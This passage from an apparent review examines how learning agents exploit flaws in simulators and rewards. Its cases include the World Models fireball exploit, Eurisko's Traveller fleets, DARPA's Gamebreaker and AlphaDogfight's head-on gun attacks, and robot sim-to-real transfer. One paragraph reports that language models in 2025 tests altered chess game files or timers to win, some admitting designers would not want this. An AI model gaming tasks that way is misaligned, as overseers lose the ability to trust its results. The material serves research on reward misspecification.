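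In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in the unusual situations that the controller steered toward. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

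To remedy this, they added randomness. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from that range. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
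| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears, because at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The sampling never reached the outcomes in which a fireball appears, so almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100 without discovering an error. The disappearing fireballs are much better evidence, because the controller had to move in a particular way to make them disappear.

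The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model, and beat the previous best of 820 on a public leaderboard. More randomness made the model too hard to learn from, although the controller trained at 1.30 was more consistent. Randomness leaves the model's errors in place but makes them less dependable, so a policy gains less by relying on them. Domain randomisation uses the same idea. The researchers could see which temperature worked because they could play 500 real games, but nobody can tune a combat simulator that way against a real enemy.

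The flaw here was in a learned model, and the closest military counterpart is a learned model of an enemy pilot. If developers trained a network on recordings of air-combat exercises and used it as the opponent, an agent might find an odd manoeuvre after which the simulated pilot never shoots. If nobody flew that manoeuvre in the exercises, developers can't tell from the recordings whether a real pilot would have fired. They can at least avoid Ha and Schmidhuber's second problem by giving the agent only what the aircraft's sensors would supply.

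### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleets

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University used Eurisko, his early AI program, to design fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Players designed fleets of warships on a fixed budget and fought them under written rules and with dice. Lenat had Eurisko produce designs and test them in combat against each other. The fleets are an awkward example of exploiting a simulator, because the game had no real counterpart for its rules to misrepresent, and winning through those rules was a legitimate way to win.

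*Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a post on a Traveller site, reproduces Eric Drexler's account from *Engines of Creation*. The other contestants in the 1981 national tournament laughed at EURISKO's fleet, which then won every round. The account includes Lenat's comment that the win was more significant because nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played.

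*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355 on a Traveller forum, lists 96 ships, 75 of which are copies of one armoured missile ship of 11,100 tons, built into a planetoid and with an agility rating of only 2. Later retellings often describe the fleet as a swarm of small, agile ships instead.

The rules favoured this kind of ship. Housman (1982), who ran tournament play, reported in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that in the first year of tournaments, contrary to many expectations, the "Rocks" had won and the nuclear missile had been the best weapon. The report covers the whole season and doesn't mention Eurisko. The draft also lists rules that players had learned to use and proposes fixes.

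| Rule in the first year | What players did with it | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles had no weight or cost, and turrets reloaded forever | Relied on missiles, with some battles passing 400 turns | Limit each turret to 30 missiles and store the rest in magazines that take up space |
| A hit weakened a ship's only battery of a weapon by one step instead of destroying it | Bought single batteries of many weapons to absorb damage | Let one hit destroy a turret battery on all but the smallest ships |
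| Bonuses could outweigh any possible dice roll | Fielded ships that opponents could not hit | Make some rolls always give a chance to hit |
| Ships with weak computers lost little by using emergency agility | Kept small missile ships in that mode all the time | Switch off the computer for firing while the mode is on |

The missile rule is a good example of an omission in a simulator. Traveller's newer rules set each missile's weight at 50 kilograms, but the tournament left this weight out, so a design that used missiles got part of its firepower without any added weight. The winning design matched the most generous rules, which suggests that Eurisko's fleet depended on this omission, but proving it would require refighting the 1981 battles with missile weight included.

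Closing loopholes also risked opening new ones. Housman wanted to let fast ships slip in among the enemy's reserves and take up positions between two enemy ships, where only those two could fire on them. One reader, commenting on a copy of the draft filed at Stanford's AI laboratory in February 1982, foresaw "problems with hiding huge battlecraft between two reserve fighters".

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again. It is unclear which of Housman's proposals they adopted. Pete, a Traveller player who tried to reconstruct both tournaments about 35 years later, found conflicting accounts of whether any special tournament rules had applied. He guessed "no" for 1981 and "probably" for 1982. According to later accounts, the organisers then threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat entered again, and he stopped entering.

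The second win is evidence that the method didn't depend on one loophole. Given new rules, the search found a new fleet that suited them. As a test of a search program this was a fair success, because the rules were the whole task. As naval advice it would have been poor wherever it relied on missiles that weigh nothing, or on the fact that each battle stood alone. A real fleet has to get home and fight again, whereas some tournament games counted every surviving ship, including those that could no longer leave. (Housman proposed counting only ships that could.)

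Defence planners who choose forces by their results in a wargame face the same danger. If the rules understate how much ammunition, fuel or maintenance forces need, for example, a search for the best-scoring force will favour those that need a lot, and the planners may then buy them. The head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials raised a similar doubt about whether a winning tactic suited air combat or only the contest.

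### Gamebreaker

In *Gamebreaker*, a call for proposals, DARPA set out to find such imbalances. It asked researchers to build AI methods that measure how balanced a game is, identify the parameters that most affect that balance, and find the smallest changes that would upset it. The call defines a balanced game as one in which equally skilled players each win about half the time. Strategy games stood in for military simulations that DARPA was still developing. The agency expected that once those simulations matured, an agent like AlphaGo could search them for the best tactics, but it saw little research on changing the game itself.

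The military wants to create imbalances in its own favour, unlike commercial designers, who look for imbalances to remove them. In DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek hoped eventually to "create imbalance in DoD simulated war games used to train warfighters". DARPA chose nine teams, each working on two games, so that a method developed on one could be tried on the other. Five teams picked StarCraft II. Northrop Grumman's team picked Command: Modern Operations, which Breaking Defense (2020) describes as a highly realistic, theatre-wide simulator of Cold War and present-day conflicts. According to Defense Daily (2020), each team received a $1 million, 18-month contract, with final demonstrations due in August and September 2021.

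*Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2021) came from BAE Systems and its partners, with Javorsek as a co-author. The researchers studied a small StarCraft II battle between human soldiers called Marines and alien creatures called Roaches. They varied the health and attack strength of both sides by up to 50% in either direction, drew 601 combinations, and had existing DeepMind agents play ten games with each, for a total of 6,010 games.

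From these games they fitted a simplified model of the battle. It divides the map into 100 squares, tracks how many healthy units each side has in each square, and adds two running scores, which makes 202 numbers in all. The next value of each number is a weighted sum of the current numbers and of their products with the four parameters. Once the weights are known, a computer can search for balanced settings without playing more games. The measure of imbalance was

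$$J(\theta)=\sum_{k=15}^{20}\left|\frac{H_M(k)}{H_M(0)}-\frac{H_R(k)}{H_R(0)}\right|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the set of four parameters, and $H_M(k)$ and $H_R(k)$ are the total health of the Marines and the Roaches at step $k$. If both sides have lost the same share of their health throughout those steps, $J$ is zero. The search found a whole surface of parameter combinations that the model predicts to be nearly balanced. Looking for settings that make $J$ large would turn the same method into a search for imbalance.

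Marine attack strength had by far the largest effect on the two scores, and the other three parameters had little. This agrees with players' existing strategy of upgrading the Marines' attack early. The method recovered a known imbalance, which is reassuring, but it didn't uncover a new one. Both scores also consist mostly of points for dead Roaches, so they are likely to understate anything that mainly affects the Marines' losses. The same agents played at every setting, on the assumption that they stayed about equally skilled, whereas a human who found that Roaches had become twice as dangerous would change tactics.

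Another study used microRTS, a simple strategy game that one of the Gamebreaker teams had also chosen. University XP's *Toward Automated Game Balance* summarises the study's method. It predicts each player's chance of winning from self-play games, identifies the parameters that cause an imbalance, and adjusts them until the game is balanced again. DARPA has since marked Gamebreaker complete, and the programme page gives no results. The published work shows that these methods can find which parameters matter in small games, but not that they found anything useful in a military wargame.

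*Where Does Balance Break?* (2026), a later study of games, maps a character's win rate in a simple duel as its attack power and speed vary. The line between fair and unfair settings is curved, and tests that vary only power or only speed can miss it. A wargame analyst who checks each assumption separately could likewise overlook two modest errors that together decide the outcome.

There is good reason to search for exploits deliberately. If a small change to a missile's assumed range reverses the result of a simulated campaign, analysts know to check that range before they trust the campaign or train an agent in it. Checking matters for training because imbalance can bias the simulated data from which models learn, as *Turn-Based Combat Arena* (2026) points out. If developers don't find an exploit early and correct the simulator, the exploit may end up in the agent's policy.

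An imbalance in a wargame might be a fact about war or a mistake in the game, and Gamebreaker's methods can't show which. DARPA planned to test the teams with changes that the government chose, partly to avoid "trivial or absurd solutions". That is a sensible way to test whether a method predicts the game, but testing whether the game predicts a war requires evidence from outside the simulator. Until someone has that evidence, an imbalance is more useful for identifying which of the game's numbers to check than as a strategy.

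### Whether understanding the designers' intent helps

The hide-and-seek agents could not have learned that their designers would object to surfing. A model trained on human play or human writing might learn this, and might therefore exploit less. Dharna and colleagues provide some support for this idea with a Minecraft agent that learned from a large collection of videos of people playing. Researchers then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless but still earned a reward, so the agent learned this trick instead of learning to make tools. Another version of the agent, which had learned from only the first few minutes of human games, didn't learn the trick. The researchers suspect that it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly.

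Human knowledge may have made it easier for an agent to find an exploit in the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers rewarded the agent for what a language model judged to be progress, and its task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. It succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which counted as success because the check was based only on what was on the screen. The game was working as intended, so this is reward misspecification. Earlier agents had never found the trick, and the researchers speculate that the language model's guidance made the new one better at exploring.

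Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that understanding the designers' intent is not enough to stop a model from exploiting a task. In tests from 2025, language models that were supposed to win at chess or speed up a program sometimes altered the game's files or the timer instead, and some acknowledged when asked that the designers would not have wanted this. Explicit instructions not to cheat helped a great deal in some tests and hardly at all in others. Dharna and colleagues concluded in 2026 that broad human knowledge had not solved the problem and could give models more ways to exploit a task. Most learned air-combat policies cannot yet learn what their designers meant, because they train from scratch on numbers such as distances and angles.

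## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, mostly by flying straight at the pilot and keeping its gun on target. The US Air Force forbids that attack in training. Observers disagreed about whether the agent had found a good tactic or a weakness in the simulator.

### Eight teams and one simulator

The fights were the finale of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA held to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, its programme for flying AI agents on real aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by staff of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and ran the events. These opponents ranged from a "zombie" that flew straight and level to an agent trained by self-play.

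DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. They began in September 2019, competed in November and January, held an online scrimmage in May, and met for the finals on 18–20 August 2020. Trevithick (2020) reports in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* that the first trial used simulated F-15s and the later ones F-16s.

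Each fight was between two aircraft at close range, with guns only. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), from the Lockheed Martin team, describes the simulator in detail. It used JSBSim, the open-source flight dynamics library that BVR Sim also uses, to model the aircraft's motion in all six degrees of freedom. Fifty times per simulated second, an agent received the state of the fight and set its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The state included the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and health, with no simulated sensor noise.

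An aircraft lost if gunfire reduced its health to zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that represented the ground. A fight that reached 300 seconds was a draw.

### What a head-on pass was worth

The simulator had no bullets. Instead, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the opponent lost health at a rate per second of

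$$D(d) = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

The damage rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. The cone narrows from about 105 feet across at its far end to 17 feet at its near end, so the most damaging shots also need the steadiest aim.

Suppose that two aircraft approach head-on at a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one of them keeps its nose on the other the whole way from 3,000 feet to 500. The damage it does is

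$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{v} = \frac{1250}{v}$$

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, with each aircraft flying at just over 500 miles per hour, the pass lasts 1.7 seconds and does 0.83 damage. Pope and colleagues do not state how much health an aircraft starts with. If it is 1, a single perfect pass at that speed removes five-sixths of the opponent's health, and a perfect pass at 1,250 feet per second or slower destroys the opponent.

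In this simulator, an agent could therefore do most of the damage needed for a kill in under two seconds from any direction, without the long, difficult manoeuvring to get behind its opponent. The opponent had the same opportunity, so the aircraft that held its aim better won the exchange.

The gun model left out several things that matter in a real head-on attack:

- **Flight time.** Suppose that shells average 3,000 feet per second and the target approaches at 750. A shell fired from 3,000 feet away arrives after 0.8 seconds, and an unexpected 9 g turn could by then have moved the target more than 90 feet to the side. From 1,000 feet away, the target has time to move only about 10 feet. The simulator allows for this roughly by reducing the damage at long range.
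- **Aiming ahead.** A real gunner has to aim in front of a target that is crossing, whereas the simulator rewards pointing straight at it. This error matters least head-on, because the target hardly crosses at all.
- **Spread and ammunition.** Real shells scatter and run out. In the simulator, a target inside the cone takes damage with certainty for as long as it stays there.
- **Sensor error.** At 1,000 feet, misjudging the target's position by 17 feet puts the aim off by a full degree, which is enough to miss the cone.
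- **Collisions and debris.** Gunfire and the floor are the only causes of defeat that Pope and colleagues list. At 1,500 feet per second, an attacker that destroys its target from 500 feet away reaches the wreckage in a third of a second.

### An agent that attacked from every side

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, finished second. It had three separately trained policies for flying the aircraft and a fourth, the policy selector, that chose among them ten times a second. Training the flying policies took up to a month.

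One of the three, the control-zone policy, fought much as pilots learn to. Its reward favoured pointing at the opponent from directly behind, in the area where the opponent can do nothing to shake off its attacker. The other two were "shooters", and their reward had the form

$$r = -\left(\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{4/9} + r_{\text{hit}} - p_{\text{hit}} - p_{\text{floor}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, $r_{\text{hit}}$ is a reward for having the opponent in the gun's aim, and the last two terms are penalties for being in the opponent's aim and for flying too low. The exponent makes the last few degrees of aim more valuable. Improving the aim from 10 degrees to 1 earns 0.18, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were simply proportional to the angle.

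This formula does not reward getting behind the opponent, and Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. That matched the contest's scoring, which also ignored direction. The control-zone reward, by contrast, included pilots' knowledge of how to win a dogfight, some of which concerns real guns and risks that the simulator left out.

The shooters also trained in an altered simulator. Every training fight began with one aircraft in the other's gun zone, and the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so the shooting would last longer.

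Head-on attacks alone were not enough to win in Lockheed Martin's tests. The final version of PHANG-MAN, which could switch between all three policies, beat one shooter flying alone 62 to 26 in 100 fights and the other 65 to 16. The team had chosen this version from 13 because it had the highest total of wins minus losses, 134 over 300 fights against three opponents. The next best had 126. If the fights were independent, luck alone would give each total a standard deviation of about 14, so chance could easily explain the eight-point gap between the top two.

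### How Heron won

Heron Systems, a company that Trevithick says had only 30 employees, trained its agent with deep reinforcement learning. According to *AI Versus Ace*, the agent had practised in 4 billion simulated fights, and the rules barred agents from learning further during the contest.

The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day of the finals and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four played knockout matches of 20 fights, each starting with neither side at an advantage. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* gives Heron's record against other programs as 213 kills and 16 losses. It describes Heron's agent turning towards its enemy at once, firing as it closed, and veering away at the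 last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

In most fights of the final, PHANG-MAN did not survive the first exchange of head-on fire, although Heron's agent was usually left with little health. Pope and colleagues counted 7% more shots on target for PHANG-MAN, their agent, than for Heron's, but PHANG-MAN's shots came from farther away and did less damage. PHANG-MAN also seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

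The gun formula shows how much more damage an agent could do in those last few hundred feet. If both agents aim perfectly until one breaks off at 800 feet, each can do the following damage in a single pass.

| Closing speed (feet per second) | Agent that fires down to 500 feet | Agent that stops at 800 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 1,250 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

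If full health is 1, the agent that keeps firing wins in one pass at any closing speed between about 970 and 1,250 feet per second. At 1,100, it wins with 12% of its own health left. This resembles the narrow victories in the final and suggests that full health was indeed close to 1. (One remark in the paper fits less well. Some training fights ended a single step after the first hit, although at the stated rate one step can remove at most 0.02.)

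Pope and colleagues suspect that PHANG-MAN broke off early because its training used ten times the normal health. With health at 10, a perfect pass at 1,500 feet per second removes only 8% of it, so a good position for the next pass is worth more than a few extra hits. The team also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs, and the agent sometimes broke off fights that it had nearly won.

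Lockheed Martin's published reward formulas suggest another cause. The policy selector earned about 4.9 for having its gun on target at 1,200 feet, 2.5 at 1,000 feet and only 0.09 at 800 feet, while the penalty for being in the opponent's aim stayed at about 5. The reward for hits dropped in the same way for all three flying policies. These rewards give an agent an incentive to break off at around 800 feet, where the contest's gun was becoming most damaging. Whichever cause mattered more, Lockheed Martin had trained its agent for a slightly different fight from the one in the contest. The result was an ordinary loss of performance between two versions of the same simulator.

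When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange with Heron's agent, it could usually gain and keep the better position. Positional fighting still worked in this simulator, but Heron's opponents rarely survived long enough to try it.

### Five fights against a pilot

Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, known by the call sign Banger. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the distance to the opponent and other data, and was meant to match the information the agent received. The agent won the first four fights with quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won* (Pressman, 2020) reported that the agent won all five fights in under two minutes. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributed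 the result to aggressive and precise manoeuvres that the pilot couldn't match.

Banger changed tactics for the last fight, after saying that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. According to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he turned at up to 9 g and descended to 13,000 feet, and for a while the agent could not get its nose low enough to shoot. The agent then got behind him and won. This shows that it could win without a head-on kill, although one fight is little evidence of how often it would. PHANG-MAN also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0, shooting from head-on and from the side.

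Ben Bell, a senior machine-learning engineer at Heron, pointed out in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the headset put the pilot at a disadvantage because it was a poor substitute for looking around a real sky. But flying in a simulator also helped Banger, who could make repeated 9 g turns without feeling them.

### Rounding errors that changed the winner

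While preparing PHANG-MAN, the Lockheed Martin team found that the same fight could end differently on different computers. Identical neural networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when they ran on a different type of graphics processor, and this was sometimes enough to change who won. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently, but did not confirm it.

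Such a small difference can matter because each decision affects the next. A slightly different rudder setting puts the aircraft in a slightly different place, and the agent responds to that position a fiftieth of a second later. If a difference of one in a million doubled every second, it would reach about 1 after 20 seconds, and two copies of the same fight would no longer resemble each other.

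To remedy this, the team trained all the policies with less precise numbers. It truncated inputs to six decimal places and control commands to two, so commands of 0.537201 and 0.537202 both became 0.53. The coarser commands did not visibly hurt performance. The two versions of the agent that used them throughout scored 116 and 134 in the team's tests, compared with 111 for an earlier version without truncation.

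Cutting off digits cannot remove every difference, however. Two commands that differ by a millionth, such as 0.539999 and 0.540000, occasionally fall on either side of a cut, and the aircraft then receive commands a hundredth apart. If commands are spread evenly, this happens to about one pair in 10,000. With four controls and 50 decisions a second, that is once every 50 seconds on average. A fight won at the first merge would usually be over by then, but one that lasted the full 300 seconds would probably still diverge.

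These differences do not show that the agents were exploiting a particular processor, since they could change the results of individual fights without changing the overall win rate. But sensors on a real aircraft err by far more than one part in a million, so a single simulated fight is a poor guide to how the same fight would go in the air. Comparisons between simulators have to use averages over many fights.

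### Simulator exploit or sound tactic

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed both the contest and Gamebreaker for DARPA, raised the possibility of an exploit soon after the finals. In remarks quoted by The Next Web, he said the agents could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about" and that there had been "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights, but he did not name a particular artifact there.

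Two features of the simulation could have produced such an artifact. DeMay and colleagues concede that the agents had unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about the state of the fight. Heron's advantage depended on holding its aim within one degree, and Bell said it won many exchanges with Lockheed Martin's agent because the other aircraft's nose was off by that much. Even a modest error in the opponent's reported position would make such aim harder to hold. The lack of simulated collisions and debris also favoured this attack more than any other, because it ends with two aircraft rushing at each other.

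By contrast, the defence analyst Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, presents the head-on shot as a real advantage of machines, which can make precise, split-second shots that one fighter pilot called "almost impossible" for humans. This is plausible because, in a pass of 1.7 seconds, the agent can correct its aim about 83 times, whereas a person with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds can respond about eight times. War has no rule against superhuman aim, and Scharre expects militaries to welcome it. (Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA and the organisers give 5–0.)

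Pilots also avoid head-on gun attacks for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which took effect a month before the finals, required attackers in training to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect within 9,000 feet. Aspect is measured from the target's tail, so this covers any attack from within 45 degrees of its nose. Since the simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, the rule would have banned every head-on shot that the simulator could count. The document also required most aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. Its replacement, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), has the same limit on head-on gun attacks.

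These are peacetime safety rules, so a ban does not determine whether a tactic would work in war. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the distance rule is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy from too close may fly into the debris. The rules cannot fully explain Banger's defeat, because a pilot in a headset could have tried head-on attacks without endangering anyone. Habits formed under the rules and the difficulty of aiming are more likely explanations.

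Part of the dispute is about how much the agent should value its own aircraft. Bell said that Heron's agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, and that it would enter a neutral merge if it saw a 51% chance of a kill. If the other 49% means losing the aircraft, equal weights give this bet an expected value of 0.02. If losing its own aircraft counted three times as much as a kill, the agent would need a chance above 75%. An aircraft that accepted a 51% bet in five fights would have about a 3% chance of surviving them all. A destroyed aircraft returns for the next round of a contest but not in real combat, so an air force would probably want a different reward. The contest reward would then be misspecified, and more accurate simulator physics would not fix it. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more cautious.

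The simulator's errors are known, and the head-on attack plausibly depended on some of them, but the results published so far do not show that it did or that correcting the errors would remove the gain. Two companies' agents learned to attack head-on, so a quirk of Heron's training is an unlikely explanation. However, both companies trained in the same simulator with the same gun, so the similarity does not show whether the gain came from real skill or simulator errors. The most likely explanation may be that machines are better at this shot but the simulator made it look easier and safer than it is.

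### A test that could settle the dispute

To find out, researchers could run Heron's agent, without retraining it, in versions of the simulator that each correct one omission. One version would add realistic noise and delay to the agent's data on its opponent's position. Another would replace the cone with a limited supply of individual shells that scatter and take time to arrive. A third would make collisions and debris fatal. The researchers would record how often the agent won in each version and how often it shot down its opponent head-on.

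Noisy sensors make every kind of gunnery harder, so the researchers would also need to test an agent that doesn't rely on the head-on attack. Lockheed Martin's control-zone policy would be a good choice, since it learned to attack from behind.

The test would need many more fights than the contest had. A 16–4 result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and five fights against one pilot are even weaker evidence about pilots in general.

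The researchers would then train new agents in the corrected simulator and see whether those agents still won by attacking head-on or attacked from behind instead.

Testing the pilots would require a separate experiment. They could practise head-on attacks in the original simulator for several weeks, without training rules, and then fight the agent again. A large improvement would suggest that habit had held them back, while no improvement would suggest that they were limited by human aim.

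Neither DeMay and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report a test of this kind. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information, estimates in place of exact knowledge, and domain randomisation among their next steps. They also suggest that PHANG-MAN might suit real missions where self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks are not feasible. Having agents fly a real jet, as DARPA's programme later did with the X-62A, can test the flight model and the sensors. But exercises don't involve firing live shells at crewed aircraft, so a computer still has to calculate which shots would have hit.

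## Walking robots and methods for closing the gap to reality

Legged robots are good for studying transfer, meaning how well a policy trained in simulation performs on the real system, because the results are easy to observe. Roboticists can train a gait in a simulator, load it onto the robot, see whether it falls and measure how far it gets.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate the reality gap from the performance gap. The performance gap belongs to one policy $\pi$ and compares its expected scores in simulation and in reality:

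$$G(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

This is the size of the error $\varepsilon(\pi)$ that training can exploit. A useful transfer method has to make $G$ small and keep the score high. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the aim of transfer as making $G$ small, but taken literally, a robot that stands still in both simulation and reality would meet that aim, because its gap is zero.

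### Early experiments with noise and real trials

Early tests used wheeled robots as well as legged ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether careful measurement and simulated noise could prevent this. They modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and set the constants in their simulator from experiments on the real machine. They then used artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies and mutates high-scoring controllers, to produce neural networks for covering ground without hitting obstacles and for driving towards a lamp.

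The researchers evolved controllers for each task in simulations with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and graded how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match depended on the noise level and was very good when the noise was realistic. The evidence is limited because the researchers graded the behaviour by eye and, as they concede, a Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

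Noise makes a simulator's errors harder for a controller to rely on, and one idea behind the experiment was that extra noise might blur those errors. More noise is not always safer, however, because a controller can come to depend on the noise itself. If random jitter always frees the simulated robot from a corner, there is no selection pressure for a controller that turns around.

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, started from the observation that solutions found in simulation often work badly on the real device. Instead of improving the simulator, they estimated where to trust it. Their transferability approach works roughly as follows:

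1. Search for high-scoring gaits in the simulator.
2. Run a few of them on the real robot and measure how far the real behaviour departs from the simulated one.
3. Fit a model that predicts this disagreement from a description of the gait.
4. Continue the search with two objectives, a high simulated score and a small predicted disagreement, and return to the robot now and then to improve the predictions.

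A gait that exploits a simulator error scores well on the first objective but badly on the second. In a fuller study of the method, the same researchers needed only about ten trials on a physical four-legged robot to find efficient gaits that transferred to it.

Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, object that such methods confine the search to what the simulator already predicts well, and that they need data from the actual platform. The first objection matters less if the behaviours the simulator predicts well include a good enough gait. The second is more serious for weapons, because an air force can fly ten test manoeuvres but can't fire missiles at enemy pilots to see how they respond.

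Using a second simulator to filter out exploits takes fewer resources. Collins and colleagues describe a project that evolved behaviours for a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in one simulator and kept only those that also worked in another. The surviving controllers did better on the real robot, after a little human help with an instability. This method catches exploits that depend on one simulator's quirks, but not those that depend on something both simulators omit.

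### How a wrong motor or contact model produces a bad gait

Most robot simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, whereas real motors lag. Suppose that a real motor's torque approaches the commanded value with a time constant of $T$ seconds. If a leg swings back and forth $f$ times a second, the motor delivers only a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f T)^2}}$$

of the torque swing that the policy asks for. With $T$ at 20 milliseconds, a leg that swings twice a second gets 97% of it. A leg that swings ten times a second gets 62%, and each push arrives about a seventh of a cycle late.

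Early in training, the simulated robot twitches its legs at many different speeds. If faster twitches move it forward slightly faster, each update makes them more common, because the simulator does not model the lag in the motors. By the end of training, the robot may walk in rapid, tiny steps. On the real robot, the lag leaves a foot pushing down when it should be lifting, and the robot trips.

The skittering gait would be a simulator exploit. If engineers added the 20-millisecond lag to the simulator and reran the same policy, the gait would collapse, while an ordinary walk would hardly change. The same wrong motor model could also cause an ordinary loss of performance, for instance if the policy had learned a slow walk that became slightly unsteady on the real robot.

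Contact with the ground offers another opportunity. To save computing time, many simulators treat the ground as a stiff spring with a damper. The foot sinks in a little, and the spring pushes it back out. The computer updates this motion in small time steps, and with the simplest updating rule (and no damper), each step of length $h$ multiplies the energy of a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ by

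$$1 + \frac{k}{m}h^2$$

In a simulation with a 5-kilogram leg, a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a time step of one millisecond, each time step adds 1% to the energy. The contact lasts about 31 time steps, so the leg leaves the ground with over a third more energy than it had on landing. A policy rewarded for speed could learn to stamp as often as possible to gain this extra energy. Running the policy again with a smaller time step can expose this kind of gait, because a time step ten times shorter reduces the gain per stamp to about 3%. Damping and better updating rules reduce the error further, but they don't make simulated contact correct. Aljalbout and colleagues list unstable grasps, spurious internal forces and unrealistic motions among the results of simplified contact.

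Designers can also discourage such gaits by penalising large or rapidly changing commands in the reward. This is common and often sensible, but it does not correct the simulator's physics errors. If the fastest gait that would work on a real robot also needs quick movements, the penalty slows the robot unnecessarily.

### Measuring the robot

The direct remedy is to find out how the real robot behaves. In system identification, engineers record the commands sent to a robot and the motion that follows, replay the commands in the simulator, and adjust its parameters $\xi$ until the two motions agree as closely as possible:

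$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_\xi \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, such as its position and joint angles, and $T$ is now the number of steps.

Different simulator settings can fit the same recording. For example, the force needed to push a block across a level table at constant speed depends on its mass times its friction coefficient, so a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.3 needs the same force as a 3-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. The difference matters if the robot later has to lift the block, because the second block is 50% heavier. The recordings therefore have to include movements that distinguish between the possible settings, and some researchers now train robots to seek out such movements.

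System identification also can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If the equations leave out motor lag, adjusting mass or friction generally won't reproduce it, and the fit may distort those values to compensate.

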